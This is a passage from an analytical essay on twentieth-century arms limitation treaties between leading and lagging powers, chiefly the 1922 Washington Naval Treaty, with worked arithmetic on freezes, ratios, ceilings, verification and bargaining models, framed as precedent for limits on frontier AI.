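# Arms limitation treaties between leading and lagging powers, and what they imply for limits on frontier AI

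## What these treaties limited and how a limit changes a lead

In an arms limitation treaty, states accept limits on the number, size, type or testing of their weapons. Some of these treaties bind states of equal strength, while others bind a leader, the state ahead in a given weapon, together with followers, which are behind and may catch up. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan negotiated several treaties of the second kind in the twentieth century. Researchers who study possible limits on frontier AI (the most capable AI models at a given time) now look to some of these treaties for precedents.

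Leading powers signed arms limitation treaties even though a limit seems to disadvantage the leader most, since the leader gives up growth it could have had while the follower may still be closing the gap. How much the leaders gave up depends on the form of the limit and on how one measures a lead, and simple arithmetic helps clarify both.

Seven treaties matter here. In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped their total tonnage of aircraft carriers and of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, then the main measure of naval strength). The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 added cruisers, destroyers and submarines, with tonnage totals for the United States, Britain and Japan only. The United States, Britain and France signed a second London treaty in 1936, which limited ship size and gun calibre,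 according to Military Wiki. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963, forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of July 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other party. SALT I, signed in May 1972, was a pair of American-Soviet agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of strategic ballistic missiles for five years, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 extends the test ban to underground explosions, but Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, judged it not on track to enter into force.

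### The forms of limit, with one set of numbers

A leader might have 100 units of some weapon and a follower 60. If, without a treaty, the leader adds 5 a year and the follower adds 10, both will have 140 after eight years.

The initial lead can be stated as a ratio (100 to 60, or 1.67), an absolute gap (40 units) or a length of time (four years, because a follower that builds 10 units a year needs four years to reach the leader's present level). Which measure matters depends on the weapon. The ratio is a fair guide for two fleets that expect to meet in one battle, but the gap matters more to a state that needs spare ships for a second ocean. Where a technology moves quickly, the leader may care mostly about time, since a head start of a few years lets it prepare a defence or the next weapon.

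The table applies the main forms of limit to these numbers. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if it dropped the limit and built 10 a year.

| Form of limit | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Gap | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 100 | 60 | 1.67 | 40 | 4 years |
| Freeze at present levels | 100 | 60 | 1.67 | 40 | 4 years |
| Fixed ratio, both cut by 20% | 80 | 48 | 1.67 | 32 | 3.2 years |
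| Fixed ratio, both grow by 50% | 150 | 90 | 1.67 | 60 | 6 years |
| Equal ceiling of 120 | 120 | 120 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Two-class treaty, follower in the forbidden class | 100 | 0 | undefined | 100 | 10 years |
| Activity ban | 100 | 60 | 1.67 | 40 | 4 years, in numbers only |

A freeze holds each party at the level it has when the parties agree. The levels in the table stay the same, but the leader gains a good deal, because without the treaty its lead would have vanished in eight years. Using an agreement to preserve a lead that would otherwise shrink is called lock-in. If the growth rates were swapped, so that the leader added 10 a year and the follower 5, the same freeze would be a sacrifice for the leader, because five years of free building would have taken it to 150 against the follower's 85, a gap of 65. Part of the puzzle therefore depends on whether the lead was growing or shrinking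 when the leader signed.

A freeze can also shift the balance, depending on which weapons it counts on its starting date. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) limited submarine missile launchers to those "operational and under construction" on the day of signature, and allowed some further launchers as replacements for older ones. Counting unfinished weapons favors the party that has more of them. If the follower in the example had 20 units under construction and the leader none, the freeze would settle at 100 to 80. The protocol to the agreement allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 launchers on submarines and the United States 710, so a freeze can leave the parties far from equal.

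A ratio treaty sets each party's allowance as a fixed share of another's. The Washington treaty is the standard case. Its text, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) from Foreign Relations of the United States, allows the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies is 5:5:3, and the leader and follower in the example are in the same proportion. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay on why states negotiate limits, uses the term *advantage* for arms control that favours one side's military position, and cites the ratio with Japan as an example.

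But a fixed ratio doesn't fix the size of the gap. If a leader with 100 units and a follower with 60 both cut by a fifth, the follower still has 60 percent of the leader's total, but the gap shrinks from 40 units to 32. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation at Washington, saw this advantage. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he recognised that in return for limits on Japan, the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened Japanese interests in the Pacific. The treaty's American supporters could therefore correctly cite the ratio, and its Japanese supporters the smaller gap. Proportional growth, by contrast, widens the gap. The 1930 treaty, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, let a party exceed its tonnage limit if an outside power's building endangered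 it, and then let the other two make a "proportionate increase". Each use of that clause would have widened the gap while keeping the ratio.

An equal ceiling sets the same absolute limit for all parties, and a follower may still build up to it. It looks like the fairest form of limit, but it reduces a lead the most. Under a ceiling of 120, the leader has to stop after four years and the follower catches up after six, two years sooner than with no treaty. Under a ceiling of 80, the leader scraps 20 units, the follower adds 20, and they are equal in two years.

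States have set equal ceilings on single categories of weapons and on whole arsenals. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan were each allowed 52,700 tons of submarines, while Japan's allowance of heavy cruisers stayed at about 60 percent of the American one. A 1974 American-Soviet framework allowed each side 2,400 missiles and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could carry several independently aimed warheads (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The 1991 START treaty reduced each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads over seven years (U.S. Department of State, *START Treaty*). Neither of these later ceilings gave up an American lead in missile numbers, because the Soviet Union already had more missiles under the 1972 freeze (encyclopedia article, *SALT Treaties*).

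A two-class treaty lets some states keep a weapon and forbids it to the rest. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other state that joins promises not to acquire one. This makes the leader's advantage over those states as large as it can be. If the leader has 100 weapons, they have none and would need ten years of building to catch up. Most of them had no weapons to surrender, so they gave up the option of building them. The treaty sets no limit on the arsenals of the nuclear-weapon states and requires only that they negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. A follower in that class with 60 weapons may therefore build up to 100 or 200.

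An activity ban forbids a way of improving weapons, such as test explosions, but leaves existing weapons in place, so counting weapons does not capture its effect. Suppose the leader has 100 weapons and the follower has 60, but the leader has tested more, so each of its weapons is worth one and a half of the follower's. Adjusted for quality, the leader is ahead 150 to 60, a ratio of 2.5. If testing continues and the follower's designs catch up, the ratio falls to 1.67, and a ban would prevent that fall. The follower may still build more of its poorer weapons, but if each side had 100, it would remain behind, at 150 to 100. This assumes that states can learn only by testing. A leader with better laboratories may keep learning under the ban, and a partial ban like that of 1963 still allows underground tests by any state able to carry them out.

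Treaties often mix these forms. The Washington treaty combined its ratio with a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific and an equal limit of 35,000 tons on each new capital ship. Competition tends to move to whatever a treaty leaves unlimited. The Washington treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons but set no limit on total cruiser tonnage. The Interim Agreement counted launchers and expressly permitted modernisation, and *SALT Treaties* notes that it did not constrain multiple warheads. If a freeze holds the leader at 100 missiles and the follower at 60, and the leader puts three warheads on each missile while the follower still has one, the leader has 300 warheads to the follower's 60, a ratio of 5, with the launcher count unchanged. A lead can therefore stay the same in the unit the treaty counts while it grows or collapses in the unit that matters in war.

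### Verification, withdrawal and breakout

These sums hold only while the parties obey the treaty, and verification means checking that they do. The Washington treaty had hardly any verification. The parties promised to tell one another when they laid down and completed replacement ships, and to give each ship's displacement and main dimensions, but the text provides for no inspection. Under the Interim Agreement, each side relied on its "national technical means", in practice mainly satellites, and undertook not to interfere with the other's or deliberately hide things from them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty goes much further, but only for states without nuclear weapons, which must accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency on all their peaceful nuclear material. As Baker describes the system, a state declares its nuclear material and where it is, and inspectors measure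 it and watch the facilities. For test bans, the main tool is a network of sensors that detect acoustic waves and airborne particles from an explosion.

What states can verify also affects what they agree to limit. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, verification was the most persistent obstacle in eight years of talks on a test ban. This was true above all for underground explosions, which could be mistaken for earthquakes in instrument readings. The Soviet Union would allow at most three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States wanted at least seven. In July 1963, Soviet Premier Nikita Khrushchev proposed a ban that excluded underground tests. His proposal covered only environments that both sides thought they could already monitor, and the negotiators finished a treaty within ten days.

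Verification has a better record than one might expect. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system of each type, whether for non-proliferation, American-Soviet arms limits or test bans, though a violation that nobody discovered would not appear in this record. Weaker earlier systems did fail. Early safeguards focused on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed a nuclear weapon despite inspections.

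A state may also leave lawfully. Most of these treaties contain a withdrawal clause, which sets how much notice a departing party must give:

- The Washington treaty ran until the end of 1936, and notice had to come at least two years ahead. If one party gave notice, the treaty ended for all five.
- The Interim Agreement lasted five years and required six months' notice, with a statement of the "extraordinary events" that had put the departing party's supreme interests at risk.
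- The Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty require three months.

Notice of withdrawal gives the other parties time to prepare while the limit still binds. Its value depends on how long the weapon takes to build. The Washington treaty's replacement rules generally allowed three years between laying a keel and retiring the old ship. A navy that gave two years' notice and obeyed the treaty until the end would therefore have revealed its plans about five years before its new battleships were ready. Three months' notice is short by comparison, particularly when a state has already prepared its tests.

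Breakout means leaving or violating a limit and building past it before the others can respond. The leader's safety from breakout depends more on its lead in time than on the ratio between the two stocks. After the 20 percent cut in the example, a follower that breaks out at 10 units a year reaches the leader's 80 in 3.2 years if the leader does nothing. If the leader notices at once and resumes building 5 a year, the follower needs 6.4 years to catch up. If the leader notices after a year, the follower needs 5.4. A follower that doubled its building capacity during the treaty years would reach 80 in 1.6 years if the leader did nothing, even though its stock stayed within the limit during those years. Very deep cuts shorten the time needed to catch up. At 10 units against 6, the ratio is still 1.67, but a follower building 10 units a year could make up the difference in about five months.

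Nuclear testing shows how quickly a limit can end. From late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all refrained from tests, on the basis of public statements rather than a treaty. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States no longer considered itself bound, but he promised advance notice of any new tests. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. The United States resumed two weeks after that.

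## Why a leading power would accept a limit, in theory

A leader that expects its lead to shrink has a reason to propose a limit early, because the limit locks in the current gap. If the leader is at 100 and the faster-building follower is at 60, a freeze today preserves a gap of 40, but the same freeze five years later preserves only 15. The scholar Hedley Bull, quoted in *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020), took a similar view of the nuclear agreements of the 1960s and early 1970s. He thought they served a joint American and Soviet interest in maintaining "the existing distribution of power".

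A declining leader can also spend more, attack before the balance turns, or retrench, which means cutting its commitments abroad until its forces can cover them. In *Strategies of Prevention*, a dissertation on dominant states and their challengers, Walker argues that such a state has more choices than war or no war. A treaty complements retrenchment, since a state can withdraw ships or troops from a region more safely if its rival there has also stopped building.

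But the follower can make the same forecast. Suppose both sides expect the follower to rise from 60 to 80 while the leader stays at 100. A freeze at 60 would leave the follower 20 units below where it expects to be, so it refuses. A freeze at 70 would still leave it 10 units short. The follower loses nothing only if the freeze is set at 80, but it would reach that level anyway, so the leader gains nothing.

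Sceptics of arms control think this explains nearly everything. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American defence-policy institute, mocks the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, adds that the United States wants stability because it likes the status quo, while its rivals want to overturn it. Other critics, whom the historian John Maurer cites in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, hold that negotiations only ratify the existing balance. Yet leading and lagging powers have signed treaties that did more than that, so they must weigh something besides the balance of forces.

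### The leader's test

The leader should accept a limit if

T + M + D > R + P + K + I

where each term is a value to the leader, all in the same unit:

- T is the relative strength it expects to have under the limit.
- M is the money it saves by building less.
- D is the reduction in dangers such as accidental war.
- R is the relative strength it expects to have if there is no limit and the race goes on.
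- P is whatever it pays the follower to sign, such as territory, trade or a concession on another weapon.
- K is its expected loss from cheating and breakout, meaning the chance of a violation times the damage.
- I is the harm done by secrets that monitoring reveals.

The follower applies the same test with its own values, except that it receives P.

In the example, if each unit of the gap is worth one point, T is 40 for the leader and R is 20. Suppose each state also gains 15 points in savings and safety, ignoring cheating and monitoring. The leader gains 35 points overall. The follower loses 20 on the balance and gains 15, for a net loss of 5. Any payment from the leader to the follower worth between 5 and 35 points therefore leaves both better off. Now suppose cheating and monitoring take 20 points from each side. The leader then gains only 15 points and the follower loses 25, so no payment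 can leave both better off.

If the two states agree about the future and care equally about the balance between them, the leader's gain from the freeze always equals the follower's loss. Locking in the lead then gives them no joint reason to sign, and only determines which state must compensate the other. A deal is possible if the two states together value the savings and safety more than they lose from cheating and monitoring.

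The theoretical case for accepting a limit comes from the bargaining theory of war, which treats war as a failure to find a deal that would have left both sides better off. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that in the field's widely used textbooks this theory has displaced the older picture of states seeking victory. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, extend it from fighting to arming. They argue that two states could in principle agree at the start on whatever outcome an arms race would produce, and save the money they would have spent on the race. Military spending is large, at about 2.2 percent of world output in 2016 by their figures.

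In the example, this means the follower should be allowed its 80 units or receive something worth 20 instead. A declining leader cannot expect to keep today's balance without giving something in return.

### What brings the follower to agree

Both states may be pessimistic about a race. The leader expects the follower to reach 80 against its own 100, a gap of 20. The follower fears that a provoked leader would build to 150 while it reached only 80, a gap of 70. A freeze at 100 to 60, a gap of 40, then looks better than a race to both, and neither has to compensate the other. But such a bargain is fragile. Fearon (1995) points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that states have reasons to misrepresent their strength, because they want good terms as well as peace. A follower that admitted its fear would invite a harder offer. Also, if one side later learns that it would have won the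 race, it will regret the treaty.

Savings and safety can also be reason enough for a deal. In a separate model by Fearon, two states decide in each period whether to build a unit of arms and then whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender. If the states are patient and value each other's territory enough, they build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. If *m* is 1.5, they stop at 3 units each, because 4 units are not enough to beat 3. If *m* is 1.2, which makes attack easier, they need 6 each. They also need more arms if a state can build more before its rival reacts. An agreement that gave each side earlier warning could let both stop at a lower level without weakening either against the other.

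The expense of deterrence may even lead to war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, compares the share of resources that a war would destroy with the share that two states spend each year on deterring each other. If deterrence takes the larger share, at least one of two very patient states prefers to fight, even leaving aside any gain from arming for a surprise attack. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of their combined resources and each side spends 12 percent of those resources on its forces. Deterrence then takes 24 percent, so at least one state prefers war. A treaty that halved both forces would cut this to 12 percent and remove the motive. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or dictatorship.

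Two states that value different things can each give up what they value less. In Maurer's example, the Washington treaty, Japan accepted the smaller battleship fleet, but the freeze on American bases in the western Pacific gave it a substantial advantage in Northeast Asia. A short freeze may also suit both a leader that wants a few quiet years to develop its next weapon and a follower that could not have expanded its production in those years anyway. Followers also have other neighbours to think about. *The rise of China, balance of power theory and US national security*, a 2018 article, argues that a state rising in a crowded region has reasons not to prey on a declining leader, and perhaps to cooperate with it.

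Offering the follower another kind of benefit depends less on luck, because the leader only needs to have something the follower wants. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state offers more on the disputed issues as long as the other state does not arm. In Fearon's related reading, the old European practice of "compensation" reduced rivals' incentive to attack a state that gained territory, because that state was expected to allow them comparable gains. A benefit that the leader can withdraw also works as a guarantee, because the follower would lose it by cheating, but one delivered in full at signing gives the follower no further reason to comply.

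The last condition is coercion, which makes refusing a limit worse for the follower than accepting it. Victors have often imposed limits after a war, as Rome did on Carthage and the Allies did on Germany at Versailles. Before a war, the leader has to threaten an attack or an arms race that the follower cannot win. Fearon's model of preventive war explains when the threat of attack is real.

In the model, a rising state and a declining state dispute something worth 1 a year to whoever holds all of it. Each year the rising state demands a share, and the declining state concedes or fights. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. The rising state's chance of winning is p₁ in the first year and p₂, which is higher, in every later year. A war costs the declining state c, and both states multiply the value of each further year by a discount factor δ, which is below 1. From the second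 year the rising state will demand p₂ + c(1 − δ), the most its rival would concede without a fight. It cannot credibly promise to demand less, because nobody could enforce the promise. The declining state therefore attacks in the first year if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose the follower's chance of winning is 40 percent now, δ is 0.9 and c is 1. The whole stream of future years is then worth 10, and an immediate war is worth 5 to the leader (60 percent of 10, minus the cost of 1). If the follower's chance will rise to 45 percent, peace is worth up to 5.05 to the leader, so it holds back. If that chance will rise to 50 percent, peace is worth at most 4.6 and the leader attacks. In Fearon's account, the leader attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects the follower to attack.

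A follower on its way to 50 percent thus has good reason to accept a limit that stops it at 45. It gives up some strength, but it can still demand 55 percent of what is in dispute from the second year on, and it avoids a war it would probably lose. Fearon notes that a rising state may limit the sources of its own new strength for this reason. In Chadefaux's model in *Bargaining over power* (2011), neither side has secrets, and shifts in power never cause war if the states can negotiate over what makes them powerful. He cites demilitarised zones and abandoned armament programmes as examples.

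The more destructive a war would be, the less credible the threat of preventive war is. In Powell's version of the model, with very patient states, a leader prefers war if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the follower's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the disputed value that fighting destroys. If war destroys a tenth of that value, a sudden rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough, but if it destroys half, no rise is large enough. So the threat can hardly explain why one well-armed nuclear power would accept another's terms, although it may explain why a state without nuclear weapons would.

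The leader must also be able to see what it wants to prevent. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises an argument made with Alexandre Debs that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, not economic growth. If the leader can see that investment perfectly, the follower does not invest, because it knows that doing so would bring on a preventive war.

An arms limit doesn't remove the problem of broken promises. A follower may sign to get through its most vulnerable years and then build. Fearon gives the example of Russia before 1914, which might have wished to promise Austria restraint in the Balkans, but he thinks the promise would have been too plainly unenforceable to be worth making. A limit on hardware is somewhat better than a promise about conduct, because a state can change its foreign policy in a day but needs years to replace a scrapped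 battleship.

Leaders can also sign bad deals. Maurer writes that a rival may trick a state that sincerely wants stability, or a politically weak government may want approval at home. He notes that some observers explain Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions by the second cause. Domestic politics can also make a limit easier to accept. If a legislature will not fund a weapon, R is already low and the government gives up little by forgoing it, as some of Nixon's defence officials concluded about missile defences.

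### Monitoring that reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman find that fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why states reject arms control, is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let inspectors in. In their model, therefore, a state that may arm decides how open to be to another state that watches it.

Arming costs k in each period and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state still detects the attempt with probability τ. Write S for what the two states together gain from the deal, which is also the largest reward the watching state could offer, and G for what the arming state gains if it succeeds instead of being caught and punished. Leaving out the small discount between one period and the next, the deal can hold if

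[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward that a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. If λ is 0.1, S is 5, k is 0.2 and G is 20, the watching state needs about a 29 percent chance of detecting cheating. If a more decisive weapon raises G to 40, it needs about 73 percent. If satellites and spies have a 50 percent chance of detecting cheating, they are good enough for the first deal, but the second requires inspectors.

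Inspectors may also learn where a base is weak, how good the other weapons are, or who in the army is disloyal. Past some level of openness, the watching state would do better to use this knowledge in an attack or an arms race than to keep the agreement. If that level corresponds to a detection chance of 60 percent, no deal on the decisive weapon is possible, because such a deal requires 73 percent. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) describes this difficulty as a central technical challenge for any new agreement.

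In the model, a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals nothing of military use, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of a violation at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a treaty. This result depends on some level of cooperation being enough to make arming visible. That is more plausible for battleships than for cyber weapons, which Coe and Vaynman give as an example of something hard to distinguish from civilian work.

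They support the model with evidence from Iraq after 1990, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after suspending its banned weapons programmes, because it expected the United States to use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Britain between the wars resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits without inspections. These arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, so the problem matters. It is harder to tell from the cases how often the problem was decisive, since a government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always object to the inspections.

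### Advantage, stability and disarmament

So far the leader has cared mainly about its position relative to the follower. Maurer connects this purpose, *advantage*, to a belief about why wars happen. People who blame aggressive states want arms control to keep peaceful states ahead, and would drop a treaty when it stops helping. People who blame dangerous weapons want *stability*, and favour permanent limits on whatever rewards striking first. People who blame arms industries and military culture want *disarmament*, and will accept a modest treaty as a step towards it. Maurer's larger point is that governments rarely choose just one of these purposes. The treaties that succeeded let officials with different purposes support the same text.

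The most serious rival to the declining-leader argument is the argument from stability, which Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin put in its classic form in 1961. Gallagher recounts in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that they held that two nuclear powers share an overriding interest in avoiding all-out war, and that the risk of such a war depends more on the technical features of their forces than on which side has more. On this view, a leader should be willing to limit even a weapon in which it is ahead, if that weapon tempts either side to fire first.

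Fearon's article also gives the arithmetic for this. Suppose a state has a 70 percent chance of winning if it strikes first and 40 percent if it strikes second, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the stakes by fighting. The 30-point advantage of striking first exceeds the combined loss of 20 points, so any division of the stakes would leave at least one side better off attacking. If a treaty changes the chances to 60 and 50 percent, neither side would do better by attacking as long as the first state gets between 50 and 60 percent of the stakes. Both states gain without either falling behind. However, Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages cause war on their own in this way. Even in July 1914, he writes, leaders did not reason that one side would always want to attack regardless of how they settled their disputes. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other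 causes of war worse.

Cameron objects on historical grounds. By 1985 Schelling himself complained that arms control had lost its way, because the superpowers haggled over numbers while improving accuracy and other features that made a first strike more feasible. Cameron concludes that stability cannot have been their main aim. They may have wanted stability and failed to get it, but Cameron also offers a more specific explanation, that both superpowers worried about power spreading to other states, including their own allies. In that case the United States and the Soviet Union were joint leaders, and they could agree without either conceding to the other because much of the burden fell on third countries.

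Official language does not always distinguish these motives. Gallagher shows that the meaning of "strategic stability" changed. Schelling and Halperin used it to mean that neither side could gain by attacking, while officials in the Reagan administration believed that it required American superiority.

### What the cases can confirm or refute

Private forecasts, refusals to limit particular weapons and the timing of exits are better evidence than speeches in favour of a treaty. If the arguments above are right, they should show the following:

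1. Leaders that signed to lock in an advantage expected it to shrink, or expected their legislatures not to pay for keeping it. A leader that signed while it expected to pull further ahead must have had another reason.
2. Followers that expected to rise obtained more than their existing share, received a payment, or faced a credible threat. If they accepted a freeze at their existing level with none of these, and without fearing a race or valuing the savings and safety, the bargaining account is wrong.
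3. A leader in search of advantage kept the weapons in which it was ahead out of the treaty. One in search of stability gave up first-strike weapons even where it led.
4. States limited what they could watch from outside, and admitted inspectors only where there was little else to see. Frequent failures over other issues, when monitoring was easy, would count against Coe and Vaynman.
5. Followers left when their prospects improved or when the leader's payment lost its value, even if the leader had kept its word. A treaty that survived a large rise in the follower's strength would suggest that the two states cared more about a shared danger than about the balance between them.

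## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922: a fixed ratio of battleships

By 1921 Britain, the United States and Japan, which had fought on the same side in the First World War, were building battleships to compete with one another. Britain had the largest fleet, the United States had the largest building programme, and Japan, with the third-largest fleet, was spending heavily to keep up.

### The building programmes

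The American programme of 1916 consisted of 16 battleships and battlecruisers. By November 1921 the navy had completed one and had the other 15 under construction, some of them more than 60 percent finished. In his speech at the opening of the Washington conference, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes said the United States had already spent over $330 million on those 15 (US Senate, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*).

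Japan was working towards an "eight-eight fleet" of eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers, which its parliament authorised in 1920. When the conference met, Japan had launched the battleship *Mutsu*, begun four more capital ships and collected material for another two. Eight further ships were only planned.

Britain had first tried restraint, as John H. Maurer describes in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), a collection of essays by historians. At the end of the war Britain cancelled three sister ships of the battlecruiser *Hood*, and Prime Minister David Lloyd George expected the United States to slow its own shipbuilding in return, but it didn't. At the Paris peace conference in 1919 he threatened to withhold British support for the League of Nations unless President Woodrow Wilson accepted a naval limit that kept Britain ahead. That failed too,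 and in the winter of 1920–21 his government reluctantly decided to compete. It expected to build at least eight new capital ships, perhaps 12, and by November 1921 it had spent money on four.

### Hughes's offer

At the first session, on 12 November 1921, Hughes proposed that nobody build capital ships for ten years, and he named the ships that each navy should give up. Some later accounts date the proposal to 21 November, but an Oregon newspaper printed the Associated Press report *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921) on 13 November.

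| | New ships | Tons when complete | Older ships | Tons | Total tons | Ships left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 618,000 | 15 | 227,740 | 845,740 | 18 |
| Britain | 4 | 172,000 | 19 | 411,375 | 583,375 | 22 |
| Japan | 7 | 289,100 | 10 | 159,828 | 448,928 | 10 |
| All three | 26 | 1,079,100 | 44 | 798,943 | 1,878,043 | 50 |

The American row matches the figures The Spectator (1921) printed a week later. The Tampa Times reported the same total tonnage as the table but 66 ships instead of 70, because the usual count leaves out four new British ships whose tonnage is included in the usual total. Neither figure includes the eight Japanese ships that existed only on paper.

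The United States offered to make 45 percent of the total cuts, mostly by giving up new ships. Britain's share was largely old ships, some of which it had already scrapped.

Hughes based the allowances on existing strength, including the work already done on unfinished ships. Counting unfinished ships weakened Japan's position. Japan had about 460,000 tons of completed ships, or 63 percent of the Americans' 728,000. Adding the new ships in the table at their full tonnage lowers that figure to 56 percent. Hughes's 60 percent lies between the two, and both are well below the 70 percent that the Japanese navy wanted.

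To stop navies from preparing for breakout, the proposal also barred them from making hull sections, engines or guns for a new capital ship until their government had authorised the ship. The final treaty dropped this rule and kept only the duty to notify the other parties of new ships. Hughes left out naval aircraft because builders could easily convert commercial aircraft to naval use.

### The final terms

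Hughes first proposed limits of 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan, as The Spectator reported at the time. The signed treaty raised all three by 5 percent, keeping the ratio at 5:5:3. The American text and the official British print (FCDO, 1924) agree on the final figures. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, gives the full ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, but the last two numbers, for France and Italy, should be 1.67, because each country was allowed 175,000 tons, a third of the American limit of 525,000.

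| | Capital-ship limit (tons) | Ships kept at the start (tons) | After permitted new ships (tons) | Carrier limit (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 500,650 | 525,850 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 580,450 | 558,950 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 301,320 | 301,320 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 221,170 (metric) | – | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 182,800 (metric) | – | 60,000 |

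The ratio applied to "replacement tonnage" (the first column), meaning the parties' fleets once they had replaced their old ships. Until then, each navy could keep the ships that the treaty listed by name. Britain was therefore still ahead in the 1920s. It started with 16 percent more tonnage than the United States and would still have 6 percent more after both had finished the new ships they were allowed. Japan would then have roughly 57 percent of the American total.

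No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches, but Britain kept the *Hood*, an existing ship of 41,200 tons. According to the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States, no party could lay down a capital ship for ten years from 12 November 1921, apart from two British ships and a few French and Italian replacements. The parties could add up to 3,000 tons to an old ship to protect it against aircraft and submarines, but with minor exceptions they could not improve its main guns or side armour. They had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make the surplus ships unfit for war and 18 months to finish scrapping them.

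Britain got its two new ships because Japan kept the *Mutsu*. Hughes had listed the *Mutsu* as unfinished and due for scrapping, but Japan had hurried to complete it and insisted on keeping it, giving up an older battleship, the *Settsu*, instead. In return, the United States completed two more ships of the *West Virginia* class and Britain built its two from scratch. Hughes's original plan would have left the United States and Japan with one 16-inch-gun battleship each and Britain with none. After the exchange, the United States had three of these ships, the most modern type, and Japan and Britain had two each. Japan thus had two-thirds as many as the United States.

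The treaty applied the same 5:5:3 ratio to carriers but left the parties plenty of room to build them. The limits were more than two-thirds higher than the 80,000 and 48,000 tons that Hughes had proposed. A single carrier could displace up to 27,000 tons, and each party could build two of up to 33,000 tons using hulls it would otherwise have scrapped. The treaty also classed every existing carrier as experimental, which allowed its owner to replace it at any age.

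France wanted a battle fleet equal to Japan's and larger than Italy's, but it got neither. Maurer attributes France's retreat from these demands mainly to cost. He adds that France had no large building programme to bargain with, whereas the three main parties all had ships to give up.

### Why Britain accepted parity

Admiral David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, intended to resign rather than be remembered for surrendering naval supremacy. Lloyd George's government also wanted to keep that supremacy but had come to doubt that Britain could. Maurer reports that even the Admiralty projected that the United States would stay ahead in an all-out battleship race. Britain owed American lenders a huge war debt, and ministers feared that naval spending would hold back the economic recovery.

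The empire was also short of forces. Erik Goldstein's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer lists revolts in Ireland and India and fighting in Egypt and Afghanistan, all in 1919. Admiral Jellicoe's survey recommended a Pacific fleet of 16 capital ships, which would have cost £14 million a year just to operate. The foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, defined Britain's aim as "to keep what we have obtained". Lloyd George compared his choice to the one in 1914, and warned that a race with the United States would produce the same tension as the earlier race with Germany.

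Britain was thus a declining leader of the kind discussed in the previous section, but it could no longer hope to lock in its superiority. It accepted equality with the United States because it expected to fall behind in a race. This equality covered only capital ships and carriers, and Britain went on claiming a larger force of cruisers, which later caused trouble. United States Cryptologic History, a study published by the NSA, reports that both navies privately agreed the treaty left Britain notably stronger at sea than the United States.

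Britain did make a concession outside the naval treaty. At the same conference, it let its twenty-year-old alliance with Japan lapse in favour of agreements that included the other powers with interests in East Asia. The Americans had wanted the alliance to end because it meant they might one day face both navies.

### Why the United States stopped building

The United States gave up the most, which is harder to explain. The General Board, a panel of senior officers in the US Navy, insisted that any agreement let the country finish the 1916 programme. Beatty also expected the United States to finish it, and thought that even a well-meaning American government could hardly abandon ships it had already begun.

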